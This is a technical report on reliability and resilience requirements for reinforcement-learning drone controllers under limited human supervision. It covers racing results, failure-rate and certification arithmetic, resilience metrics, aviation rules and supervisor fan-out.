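# Reliability and Resilience Requirements for AI-Controlled Drones Under Limited Supervision

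## How a learned controller flies a drone, and who watches it

A drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board. Most small drones are quadcopters, which have four propellers, each with its own motor. A quadcopter climbs, tilts and turns by changing the speeds of its motors, because it has no rudder or flaps. Flying one therefore means setting four motor speeds. For a long time, either a person with a radio transmitter or a program in which engineers had written every rule did this. Increasingly, a learned controller does it instead. A learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into flight decisions. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from data or by trial and error.

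### One control cycle

Whatever flies the drone, the system repeats the same loop many times a second. It reads the sensors, estimates where the drone is and how it is moving, chooses an action and drives the motors. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in full for the racing software their group at Delft University of Technology wrote.

Their 966-gram drone carries one camera, which takes 90 images a second, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration 1,000 times a second and rotation 2,000 times a second. A neural network marks the pixels in each image that belong to a race gate. Hand-written code then fits straight lines to the marked shape, finds the corners where the lines cross, and uses the gate's size and position on the track to work out where the camera was.

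That position fix goes into a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining measurements that are each a little wrong. Between images, the filter uses the IMU to update its estimate of the drone's position, velocity and orientation, called the state estimate. When a fix arrives, the filter uses it to correct the estimate, or discards it if it lies too far from the prediction.

The policy, which maps each observation to an action, is a second neural network, a tiny one with three layers of 64 neurons. It takes in 24 numbers, including the drone's position and velocity relative to the next gate, its orientation, and the position of the gate after that. It outputs four numbers, one command per motor. The policy runs 500 times a second, so it sends five or six sets of motor commands for every new image, and a command can jump from zero to full power between one cycle and the next.

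This policy receives a state estimate rather than images. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that the control network treats this estimate as perfect, which it never is. If the estimate is off by a metre, the policy flies an otherwise excellent line a metre off course, toward a gate whose opening is 1.5 metres wide.

### Where learning can enter

In the classical design, engineers write three parts. Perception estimates the drone's state, planning computes a path with exact timing, and control makes the drone follow it. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (Hanover, Loquercio and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes how a network can replace one or more of these parts. Networks that find the gates in the image were already standard in racing by then. There was less agreement about planning. A separate planner is easy to reuse for other jobs, such as search and rescue, but when the real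 flight drifts from the plan, the errors can compound until the system fails.

Learned guidance replaces the planner. Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to steer a simulated quadcopter past obstacles to a goal. Its observation is a depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance instead of a color, plus the distance and bearing to the goal. Its action is a forward speed and a turn rate, which other software has to translate into motor speeds.

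Most learned racing controllers also stopped one level above the motors. They requested a total thrust and a rate of rotation, and a conventional low-level controller adjusted the motors to match. MonoRace removes that controller and uses a single network for both guidance and low-level control. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) uses one learned system to turn gate outlines, rotation rates and motor speeds into motor commands, with no Kalman filter in between. It reached 21 metres per second in real flight. The paper's description of the system as going directly from pixels to motor commands slightly overstates this, since a separate network first turns the camera image into a black-and-white gate mask.

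Merging the parts into one network can make crashes harder to diagnose. MonoRace produces an explicit state estimate, so after a crash the team could draw the gates where the estimate placed them and compare the drawing with the recorded images. A single network for the whole chain has no such intermediate result unless its designers build one in.

### Learning from reward

The flight policies in all three of these systems come from reinforcement learning. In a simulator, the network receives an observation and puts out an action. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a number, the reward. Over a great many attempts, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Formally, it searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

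$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less.

Engineers write a reward for the controller to learn from, rather than instructions for how to fly. Hickling and colleagues gave 5 points for reaching the goal, took away 2 for a crash, added a bonus at checkpoints and otherwise rewarded progress toward the goal. The MonoRace reward gives points for progress toward the next gate and, in most versions, for passing it. It subtracts points for crashing, for crossing a gate off center and for letting the next gate drift more than 60 degrees from the camera's axis.

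A reward like this leaves much of the drone's behavior unspecified. One early MonoRace policy switched the motors between minimum and maximum power, with almost nothing in between, which overheated them. After seeing this, the team added a penalty for abrupt changes in the motor commands.

If the controller had been written by hand, somebody might well have found that habit by reading the program. A hand-written controller's rules and limits are in its code, and for some classical designs engineers can prove how much disturbance the controller will tolerate. The code that runs a trained network only multiplies and adds. The drone's behavior depends on the network's weights. A network of MonoRace's size has about 10,000 of them, and no single weight means anything by itself. Hickling and colleagues use the term "closed-box" for this.

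Engineers can partly verify or interpret some neural controllers. Hanover and colleagues cite controllers with mathematical proofs of stability, but describe such proofs as hard to obtain. Verraest and colleagues trained their system so that an engineer can decode its internal memory into an estimated position, velocity and camera angle. This helps a good deal in explaining a flight afterwards, but it does not show how the network will respond to untested inputs.

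### What learned controllers can do now

Racing gives the clearest measurements. In 2016, at the first autonomous race in the series that Bahnam and colleagues trace, the top speed was 0.6 metres per second, slower than walking pace. In 2022, a drone from the University of Zurich beat champion pilots, though on an indoor track under controlled conditions. The 2023 survey's history ends at about that point.

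In April 2025, MonoRace beat human pilots at an independently organized event in Abu Dhabi, in a hall with no external positioning system. It reached 28 metres per second, about 100 kilometres per hour, and eliminated three human world champions in a row. *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026, and DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, called the win the first by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international racing competition. (The race took place on April 11 and 12, not in November 2025 as the article says.) However, the heat results list no finishing time for any of the three champions, or for the AI drone in the final, so the champions seem to have lost partly by failing to finish.

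Human pilots came out ahead in two other contests. *On Your Own* (2025), which also compared human and machine without external sensing on the track, reports a best lap of 5.04 seconds for the human and 5.60 for the drone. When the Abu Dhabi championship returned on January 21 and 22, 2026, TII Racing set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026), then lost the final to a human pilot, Minchan Kim, by five heats to four. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that the AI drone clipped a gate in the deciding heat and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said the difference between the human and the AI was the ability to recover. She said unfamiliar lighting could upset the camera, and a drone flying close by could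 disturb the sensors until the AI lost control. Four AI drones also raced each other at the event, and only one finished.

By late 2026 some races had no human pilots. About 3,000 teams entered the AI Grand Prix, a contest set up by the American defense company Anduril. Every team flies the same drone, which has a single camera, and no team knows in advance where the gates will be. Brejlová describes the semifinal in California in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* ("From thousands of teams to the top ten"), an article on the Czech site Lupa.cz. One team's drone took off at full speed and crashed into the frame of the first gate. A Czech team, which flew so cautiously that one of its founders compared the drone to a robot vacuum cleaner, reached the final.

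So speed has improved more than dependability. MonoRace's most reliable network succeeded in 88.4% of its 43 flights, and most of the failures were related to development work or hardware. The faster network that won the time trial succeeded in five of its seven flights. It crashed in the other two because hard maneuvers and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit, which made the state estimate wrong. On other flights, interference from the camera cable corrupted the images. The drone finished one run with half of its images damaged. On another, with three quarters damaged, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, got through one gate and hit the next.

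Nobody was attacking these drones. In the sensor failures, however, the policy was working but received bad inputs, and an attacker with access to the sensors could cause the same problem. There is less evidence on learned guidance. Hickling and colleagues' network completed 97% of its runs through a validation course, all in simulation.

### Three ways to supervise

A person can supervise a drone that flies itself in three ways. Under *approval*, often called "human in the loop", the drone's software proposes an action and waits until a person agrees. Under *monitoring*, often called "human on the loop", the drone acts on its own while a person follows the flight and can step in. Under *on-call* supervision, nobody follows the flight, and the software alerts a person when something needs attention.

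Learned controllers make decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one, so approval has to cover something larger, such as a route or a landing. MonoRace issues new motor commands every 2 milliseconds, and even the slower guidance network of Hickling and colleagues takes only about 0.05 seconds per decision.

Whether a person can monitor a drone effectively depends heavily on its speed. If a supervisor needs one second to notice a problem and react, MonoRace at top speed covers 28 metres in that time, almost the width of the hall it raced in. A drone moving at a brisk walking pace covers 1.5 metres. The supervisor has a fair chance of intervening in time with the slow drone and practically none with the fast one. At the AI Grand Prix, the Czech team put its drone on the start, stepped back and, by Brejlová's account, could then only watch, so nobody was supervising it in any useful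 sense.

On-call supervision saves the most labor, but the software has to detect when a person is needed. If an attack leaves every reading looking normal to the software, no call goes out, and the person on duty learns of the attack only after the drone crashes. Limited supervision includes both this arrangement and monitoring in which one person watches too many drones to give any single flight continuous attention.

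### The argument for automatic detection

Hickling and colleagues draw a conclusion from this situation. Two of them worked at City, University of London, and the third at the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and their concern is partly military: an attacker who manipulates a drone's sensor data could keep it out of an area. Their argument takes up one paragraph. In steps, it runs like this:

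1. Autonomous drones can succeed only if their AI is highly reliable and resilient. *(Partly empirical. How often a given failure rate ruins a mission is a matter of fact. What rate is acceptable is a choice.)*
2. Attacks on sensor data can destroy that reliability. *(Empirical.)*
3. Constant supervision would remove many of the benefits of autonomous drones. *(Empirical as far as the costs go. Which benefits are worth keeping is a judgment.)*
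4. So drones must operate with limited oversight. *(A practical conclusion from premise 3. It holds only if the benefits outweigh the accidents that supervision would have prevented.)*
5. Therefore drones need attack detection that is automatic, works in real time and is highly certain. *(The conclusion.)*

The support for these steps is uneven. Premise 2 is supported by a simulation experiment in which an attack on the depth image cut the completion rate from 97% to 35%. Premise 3 is stated in half a sentence, without evidence. The founders of the Czech racing team offer some support for it. They told Brejlová that drone pilots at the front have to stay within radio range and that operators are scarce anyway, so it would be best to leave the pilot out. But they were describing their own startup's market, and their argument concerns piloting, which demands more of a person than watching does.

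The step from 4 to 5 also relies on premises the paragraph does not state. One is that a supervisor who has a light workload or is on call would miss the attack or catch it too late. Whether this is true has to be tested, and the answer probably differs between a racing drone and a slow one.

Another is that the drone has to notice the attack at all. A controller that kept flying correctly under attack might not need an alarm. Hickling and colleagues grant that robust training can protect a network, but object that it "will not alert the user to the attack". It is a separate question whether the user needs the alert when the protection has worked, and so is how often the protection works.

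The last unstated premise is that an alarm helps. In this design, the drone stops when the detector fires, which is sensible for a slow quadcopter in a simulated arena. But a drone flying at 28 metres per second cannot stop immediately, and one whose position estimate is under attack may not be able to hover in place.

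## Reliability and resilience as measurable requirements

The case for automatic detection assumes that autonomous drones must be highly reliable and resilient. "Highly" is too vague to test, so an engineer needs a number, the conditions it applies to, and a procedure for checking whether the drone meets it. Aviation has had these for reliability for decades, although some of the assumptions behind them fit learned controllers badly. Resilience is harder to specify, partly because standards bodies have not agreed on a definition.

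### Definitions that disagree

Five documents give a fair picture of how the terms "reliability" and "resilience" are currently used. NIST, the American standards institute, published *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) as part of its general guidance on AI risk, which it is now revising. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, included a glossary in the 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning. *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms for GuardAI, a European research project whose test cases include monitoring by drone. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2026) is a new international standard on resilience alone, and *ISO 25010* summarizes an existing standard on software quality.

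| | Reliability | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Keeping up performance in a variety of circumstances | Withstanding adverse events or degrading safely; also, returning to normal afterwards |
| EASA | The probability of performing a required function, without failure, for a specified time under specified conditions | Keeping up performance in all foreseeable conditions | Continuing to operate while a fault or error is present |
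| Savva and colleagues | Consistent behavior | Resistance to adversarial perturbations | Ability to recover |
| ISO/IEC (robustness as in the 2024 draft) | – | Working correctly despite invalid inputs or a stressful environment | Avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity |
| *ISO 25010* | Performing specified functions for a specified time under specified conditions, with fault tolerance and recoverability included | – | – |

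Definitions of reliability nearly agree, and EASA's is the most convenient because it makes reliability a probability. A requirement based on it must specify the function, the duration and the operating conditions, because "99.9% reliable" is meaningless without them. The GuardAI usage is looser. A drone that hits the same gate on every lap would satisfy it, since its behavior is perfectly consistent.

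Definitions of robustness differ mainly in the range of conditions they cover. EASA's covers "all foreseeable conditions", which for a learned component include adversarial inputs and data unlike the training data. The AI quality standard ISO/IEC 25059, as quoted by arc42, requires correct functioning "under any circumstances", which no test could establish. Savva and colleagues use the term only for robustness to attacks. A drone that copes with fog and rain but fails under slight adversarial noise is therefore fairly robust by NIST's definition but not at all robust by theirs.

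One narrow part of robustness does have an exact definition. EASA calls a model stable if a small change in its input can cause only a small change in its output:

$$\|x'-x\|<\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x')-f(x)\|<\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the normal input, $x'$ is the disturbed input and $f$ is the network. The engineer chooses the limits $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. For a guidance network, the requirement might be that changing every distance in the depth image by up to a centimetre shifts the turn rate by at most two degrees per second. Engineers can test this requirement, and for small networks they can sometimes prove it. Meeting it does not show that the undisturbed command was good. A draft ISO/IEC standard on neural networks defines stability more strictly, as an output that does not change at all under the specified disturbances. That definition is reasonable for a network that labels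 images, but much less so for one that sets motor speeds.

Sources disagree most about the meaning of resilience. Savva and colleagues define it only as recovery from a disruption, EASA only as continuing to operate through one, and NIST as both. The term's history explains the disagreement. According to the 2024 draft of the ISO/IEC standard, resilience originally meant recovering from a disruption, and engineers later added withstanding it and, most recently, avoiding it. *System Resilience*, an article in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, reports that some practitioners still count only what a system does after it encounters adversity.

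These differences would affect how a real drone is rated. Suppose a quadcopter loses its camera for two seconds, hovers, gets the picture back and flies on. It is resilient under GuardAI's definition because it recovered. Whether it is resilient under EASA's depends on whether hovering counts as continuing to operate. Under ISO 25010, the recovery counts toward its reliability. Suppose another drone loses its camera for the same two seconds but flies on without deviating. Most people would call it the better drone, but GuardAI's definition of resilience does not apply to it because it has nothing to recover from.

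An unsupervised drone should both keep its essential functions during a fault or attack and restore the rest afterwards. Robustness is then one part of resilience, and reliability is still a probability.

### Reliability as a failure rate

If failures arrive at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of flying for $t$ hours without one is

$$R(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

A drone that fails once per 1,000 hours on average completes a ten-minute flight with probability $e^{-1/6000}$, or about 99.98%. To complete 99.9% of ten-minute flights, a drone can fail at most about 0.006 times an hour, or once in 167 hours. These figures describe the same performance, although the completion rate sounds much better than the failure rate. At that rate, an operator making 1,000 ten-minute flights a day would average one failure a day.

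A constant rate means that the past does not matter: a drone that has flown for five hours is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just taken off. For electronic parts in the middle of their life this is a reasonable approximation. When the rate varies, $\lambda t$ gives way to the rate added up over the flight:

$$R(t)=\exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(s)\,ds\right)$$

A learned controller needs this more general version because its errors depend on changes in its input rather than on wear. The errors cluster where the input differs from the network's training data. EASA calls such inputs "out of distribution" and warns in its glossary that data collected at another time or in another environment will probably qualify.

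A drone's failure rate depends on both its controller and its route. Consider a hypothetical delivery drone whose controller fails once in 100,000 hours in ordinary light, but once in 100 hours when a low sun shines straight into the camera. If low sun makes up 1% of its flying time, the overall rate is about 11 failures per 100,000 hours. On a new route where low sun makes up 10%, the same controller fails about 101 times per 100,000 hours. A single $\lambda$ measured on the old route would therefore understate the failure rate on the new one by a factor of about nine.

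One remedy is to list the conditions a drone may fly in and test all of them. EASA calls this list the operational design domain. It uses the term "novelty" for inputs that fall within every listed limit but should have been outside the domain, because the list omits a quantity that matters. For example, if the list covers wind, rain and brightness but not the angle of the sun, low-sun flights all count as normal.

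### When many drones fail for one reason

The drones in a fleet usually all run the same weights, which makes simultaneous failures more likely even when the average number of losses stays the same. Suppose 100 drones fly at once and each has a 0.1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing two or more is about 0.5%, and losing all 100 is practically impossible. At the opposite extreme, the drones fail only when they all meet a condition their shared network cannot handle, so there is a 0.1% chance of losing all 100. The operator loses an average of 0.1 drones per outing in both cases, but losing the whole fleet at once could put the company out of business.

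Shared weights also make a spare computer less useful. Two independent computers that each fail once in 1,000 flights will fail together on about one flight in a million. But two copies of one network, given the same camera image, make the same mistake, so the second copy protects against a broken chip but not a wrong decision. ISO/IEC's draft therefore recommends diversification, which means using different technologies, data sources or suppliers so that one weakness does not affect everything.

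In May 2026, about 1,000 drones were performing over Darling Harbour for the Vivid Sydney festival when many of them left the formation and almost 90 fell into the water. Mejias and Roberts (2026) report in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* that the failure was blamed on radio interference. That cause has not been confirmed, but the losses were too numerous to be a coincidence and point to a shared cause. If each drone had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, one loss would be typical and ninety would be essentially impossible.

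But show drones normally use satellite positioning to follow paths that a designer has computed in advance, and no neural network decides where they go. The Sydney drones seem to have shared a radio environment rather than a flawed policy. The event is therefore good evidence that fleets can fail together, but it doesn't tell us how often learned controllers do. More than 900 of the drones also stayed up, so the outcome was somewhere between the two extremes in the calculation above.

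### From decisions to flights

Machine learning researchers tend to report errors per decision, while passengers, customers and regulators care about flights. The conversion is harsh. Take a guidance network that needs 0.076 seconds for each decision, somewhat slower than the one Hickling and colleagues built. It makes about 13 decisions a second and about 7,900 in ten minutes. If each has an independent probability $p$ of being a critical error, one that brings the drone down by itself, the flight succeeds with probability

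$$(1-p)^{7900}$$

For this to reach 99.9%, $p$ must be about 1 in 8 million. A network that gets 99.9% of its individual decisions right, a high score in most of machine learning, would have about a 0.04% chance of completing the flight.

Two things make this result less demanding. First, most wrong decisions are not critical, because the next decision can correct them 0.076 seconds later, when a drone flying at 1.5 metres per second has moved only 11 centimetres. Second, errors are not independent, because successive images look nearly alike and a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. If critical errors always came in runs of 50, lasting just under four seconds, one ruined flight in 1,000 would account for 50 errors among 7.9 million decisions. The drone could then meet the same 99.9% target with one critical error in about 158,000 decisions.

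That is fifty times more lenient, but it is not very reassuring, because when errors come in runs, the next decision no longer corrects the last one. A requirement should limit the number of dangerous runs per flight hour, which a per-decision accuracy score does not measure.

### What it costs to prove a low failure rate

Suppose an authority wants fewer than one failure per 100,000 flight hours, shown with 95% confidence. The manufacturer flies for $T$ hours and nothing fails. A drone that sat exactly on the limit, with $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ per hour, would get through those hours by luck with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. The test is long enough when this luck has shrunk to 5%:

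$$T=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}=\frac{3.0}{10^{-5}}\approx 300{,}000\text{ hours}$$

One drone flying day and night would need 34 years to accumulate 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred drones flying ten hours a day would need 300 days, and a single failure would raise the required total to about 474,000 hours. This calculation also treats every hour as independent evidence. If failures depend on conditions, hours flown by a hundred drones over one town during one mild summer are weaker evidence than their total suggests, because they cover such a narrow range of conditions.

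Nobody outside a large company or an air force has 300,000 hours of flight with a single learned controller, and the racing results show how far the published record falls short of that. MonoRace's 88.4% success rate over 43 flights is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to 96%. The faster network's five successes in seven flights are compatible with anything from 29% to 96%. It would be unfair to fault these teams for this, since they were trying to win races rather than certify a controller. But a claim of even 99% reliability would need about 300 consecutive flights without a failure.

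Retraining a neural network can change every weight at once, which makes it harder to argue that earlier test hours still count. With hand-written software, an engineer who changes the landing routine can usually argue that the cruise routine is untouched and that its test hours remain valid. *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* (Sheh, Geappen and Harriss, 2024) illustrates the problem with a machine that learns to catch a ball by practice. If the machine is moved to the Moon, it has to relearn the catch, and no one can tell whether some part of its behavior still relies on the Earth's gravity. If a program instead calculates the trajectory from physics, an engineer can simply change the gravity term.

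Restarting the count after every update is cautious, but it can make the target impossible to demonstrate. If the hundred drones in the example receive new weights every 90 days, each version collects 90,000 hours. Even with no failures, the company could then show a rate no better than one failure in 30,000 hours, which falls short of the target however good the drones are. Discarding all the earlier evidence also seems wrong, because a slightly retrained network usually behaves much like its predecessor. How much of that evidence should count toward the new version is an open question. Replaying old flights in simulation and releasing the new version to a few drones first both help, but neither gives a number that can be used in the formula.

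### Why a measured failure rate leaves out the attacker

Everything so far has treated trouble as something that happens by chance. A failure rate is an average over the conditions a drone happens to meet, weighted by how often they occur. An attacker does not sample from those conditions. The relevant quantity is the worst case within the attacker's reach:

$$\text{tested: } \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{failure}(x)\big]\qquad\text{attacked: } \max_{\|\eta\|\le\delta}\ \text{failure}(x+\eta)$$

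where $x$ is an input from normal flight and $\eta$ is a change of limited size that the attacker picks. The two can be almost unrelated. Imagine a pattern of pixel changes that makes the network steer into a wall, and that ordinary camera noise would produce once in a trillion hours. Three hundred thousand hours of testing would never come across it, while an attacker who can calculate it can use it on every flight. The nearest thing to a measured example is the fall from 97% to 35% in Hickling and colleagues' simulation, where nothing about the first figure would have let anyone guess the second.

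A risk analyst might try to patch the formula by adding a term for attacks:

$$\lambda_{\text{total}}=\lambda+a\,s$$

with $a$ the number of attacks per flight hour and $s$ the probability that an attack succeeds. This is correct and not much use, because neither $a$ nor $s$ behaves like a property of the aircraft. Testers can measure $s$ for the attacks they try, but an attacker is free to use a better one, so the result is a lower bound. And $a$ depends on what people want. A drone nobody cared to attack last year may become a target the week someone publishes a method that works on it, and the method will work on every drone with the same weights. Sheh and colleagues make a related point about motives. Some attackers only want disruption and publicity, and others break into a drone because it is the least protected way into its owner's network, so operators who thought themselves unlikely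 targets may have to think again.

Defenses against strong attacks are also a long way from the failure rates that flight requires. Savva and colleagues developed a method that cleans an image before the network sees it. Against attacks designed with the defense in mind, it raised accuracy from 55.7% for the standard version of the technique to 74.3%. That is a real improvement on a hard problem, and it still leaves roughly one attacked image in four misread, where the flight calculation above had room for one critical error in 8 million decisions. (The task was naming the object in a picture, not flying, so the comparison is only about orders of magnitude.)

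Attacks do not cause failures at a stable rate, so a better measure is how much performance a drone loses under a given attack and how quickly it recovers.

### Measuring resilience with a curve

Choose something the drone is supposed to deliver, such as progress toward its destination, and plot it over time as a fraction $P(t)$ of its normal value. In undisturbed flight the curve stays at 1. When a fault or attack begins it drops, stays down for a while and, if all goes well, climbs back. Three measurements describe the dip: its depth, the time until the curve is back to normal, and the area between the curve and the normal level,

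$$L=\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\big(1-P(t)\big)\,dt$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the disturbance and $t_1$ the moment of recovery. The area comes out in seconds of normal performance lost.

Suppose jamming disables satellite navigation on two drones that normally fly at 10 metres per second. Drone A switches to its camera and flies at 2 metres per second for 20 seconds, then accelerates steadily to full speed over another 20. Drone B stops for 10 seconds while it determines its position, then returns to full speed over 5.

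| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | 80% | 100% |
| Time to recover | 40 s | 15 s |
| Area lost | 0.8 × 20 + ½ × 0.8 × 20 = 24 s | 1 × 10 + ½ × 1 × 5 = 12.5 s |
| Distance behind schedule | 240 m | 125 m |

Drone B loses more capability at the worst moment but less overall. B is clearly better for parcel delivery, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so it needs to behave more like A. A resilience requirement therefore needs more than one number. ISO/IEC's draft asks project planners to set an acceptable time to recovery and a minimum acceptable capability, which are two of the three measurements. A usable requirement for these drones might be that they hold position to within 3 metres throughout satellite jamming of up to a minute and return to full speed within 30 seconds afterwards.

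The curve's area measures only accumulated delay, so a drone that hits a bystander could have the same area as one that arrives four minutes late. Safety limits therefore have to be set separately, as things the drone may never do. The measurement also has to come from outside the drone. Under spoofing, the drone's own position estimate puts it exactly on course, and a curve drawn from that estimate stays flat at 1 while the aircraft flies somewhere else. On a test range, engineers can compare the estimate with tracking cameras. In service they have no such independent check, which is the practical reason a drone might need a detector.

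Another question is whether to compare performance with the drone's own normal level or with a fixed one. Savva and colleagues tested a network that finds vehicles in aerial images, once with a color camera alone and once with an infrared camera added. Adding random noise cut mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100%, from 39.87% to 16.23% for the color camera and from 53.31% to 20.89% for the pair. They conclude that the pair holds up better, and in absolute terms it does. Relative to their normal levels, however, the pair lost 61% and the single camera 59%. If robustness means how little performance falls, adding the infrared camera did not improve it. The camera raised the normal score, and part of that gain remained under noise.

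A resilience curve describes the response to one disturbance, so a thorough requirement lists faults and attacks and sets limits for each. An attacker will look for something that is not on the list. The requirement is still an improvement over a failure rate, because its tests include deliberate attempts to make the drone fail.

### What aviation authorities ask for

The central document for many drone operations is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. An operator first scores the danger to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then scores the danger to other aircraft. The two scores determine one of six assurance levels, which sets how strictly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives. Each step up corresponds to a tenfold lower rate of losing control, from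 about one loss in 10 flight hours at level I to one in a million at level VI. By the arithmetic above, showing that a drone meets the level IV rate through flight testing alone would take about 30,000 hours, and level V would take 300,000.

In SORA, robustness describes a safety measure rather than a controller, and combines how much risk the measure removes with how good the evidence for it is. SORA has no separate requirements for learned components. It originally excluded security, except where security overlaps with airworthiness, as in protection against unlawful radio interference. JARUS later added an extension on cyber risks.

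The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a more direct approach with its durability and reliability testing, through which Matternet's M2 delivery drone received its type certificate in 2022. The manufacturer flies the aircraft within its intended limits for a required amount of time. No failure may lead to a crash, a loss of control, a departure from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery zone. This suits a learned controller in one respect, since the test measures what the aircraft does and nobody has to explain the controller's weights. It has the same weaknesses as any proof based on flight hours. The FAA's criteria also require manufacturers to test all software that could affect safety, to keep track of its versions, and to protect the aircraft against intentional unauthorized electronic interactions. This last requirement plainly covers a hijacked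 radio link, but it is much less clear whether it covers a printed pattern on a wall that fools the camera, because the attacker sends nothing electronic to the drone.

Of the three, only Europe is writing rules specifically for learned components. On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as a generic framework, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, would carry over into the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those affected. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. In the same paper, EASA notes that AI systems may be sensitive to cyber threats and model updates,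 among other things. It asks for evidence, including robustness tests and monitoring in operation, that a system works safely within its declared domain.

The proposal has a large gap for the drones in this report. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of data, but leaves reinforcement learning for later. Reinforcement learning produced the policies of MonoRace, SkyDreamer and Hickling and colleagues. EASA also based the proposal on its 2024 concept paper, which covers only AI that assists people or acts under their oversight. A drone under limited supervision mostly belongs one level higher, in EASA's Level 3, where AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

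EASA has begun to fill the gap with a draft of the concept paper's next edition, released in June 2026. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, including operations where the human is remote or not present. Comments closed on August 12. A concept paper is only guidance, and binding rules for drones that use reinforcement learning and fly without human supervision are probably some years away. EASA is addressing lighter drones separately. In July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EASA consults on guidance for drone airworthiness* (2025), it opened a consultation on airworthiness guidance for drones that do not need certification.

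NPA 2025-07 responds to the European Union's AI Act, so the Act's wording on attacks is likely to shape whatever follows. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, concludes that robustness and cybersecurity both mean resilience against disruptions of performance. The Act puts errors and faults under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, the reverse of GuardAI's usage. For attacks, including adversarial inputs, it calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them "where appropriate". iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard, repeats the list. Detection is therefore one possible measure among several, and a manufacturer who could show that prevention was enough could argue for leaving the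 detector out.

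## What constant human supervision costs and what it can catch

A manufacturer who leaves out automatic detection could rely on a person instead. Hickling and colleagues reject that option because they think constant supervision would remove many of the benefits of autonomy. The manufacturer would have to pay the supervisor and depend on a radio link, and people react slowly and find it difficult to pay attention when nothing happens. Wages per flight fall quickly when one person watches several drones, but that person is less likely to notice trouble on any one of them.

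### Wages

Suppose a supervisor costs the operator 40 dollars an hour, a made-up but plausible figure, and each delivery flight takes ten minutes. If the supervisor always has $N$ drones in the air, the labor cost per flight is $40/(6N)$ dollars.

| Drones per supervisor | Labor cost per flight |
|---|---|
| 1 | $6.67 |
| 5 | $1.33 |
| 20 | $0.33 |
| 50 | $0.13 |

A coffee delivery company probably cannot afford $6.67 a flight for supervision, but it can afford 33 cents, the cost when one person supervises 20 drones. Going from one drone per person to five saves $5.34 a flight, while going from 20 to 50 saves only 20 cents. Wages are therefore a strong argument against assigning a supervisor to each drone, but they become a weak one once each supervisor handles 20. The argument is also weak for expensive flights, such as inspecting a power line that would otherwise require a helicopter crew,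 because a full-time supervisor is a small part of the total cost.

Real costs are higher than those in the table because demand varies. Staffing one post around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, even though there may be only two drones to watch at three in the morning.

### How many drones one person can handle

Researchers call the number of robots one person can manage the *fan-out*. The usual formula goes back to work by Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich in the early 2000s:

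$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}+1$$

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a drone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore its performance. If each drone can fly unattended for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise 20 drones, attending to the other 19 while the first flies unattended.

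With 20 drones, however, the supervisor has no spare time, so each drone would have to need help just as the supervisor finished with the one before. In practice, some requests will coincide. If the gaps and the handling times both vary randomly around their averages (with exponential distributions, the standard assumption in queueing theory), a drone waits about three minutes for help on average, compared with 41 seconds when there are ten drones.

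An attack can also shorten the neglect time, which is how long a drone can safely be left alone. If a compromised guidance network is steering a drone toward a wall, the operator may have five seconds to intervene. If correcting the drone takes a minute, the fan-out, or number of drones one person can supervise, is 5/60 + 1, or about 1.08. One person can then supervise only one drone, and would have to be watching it already. If the same attack hits 20 drones at once and each needs a minute of one operator's attention, the last drone waits 19 minutes.

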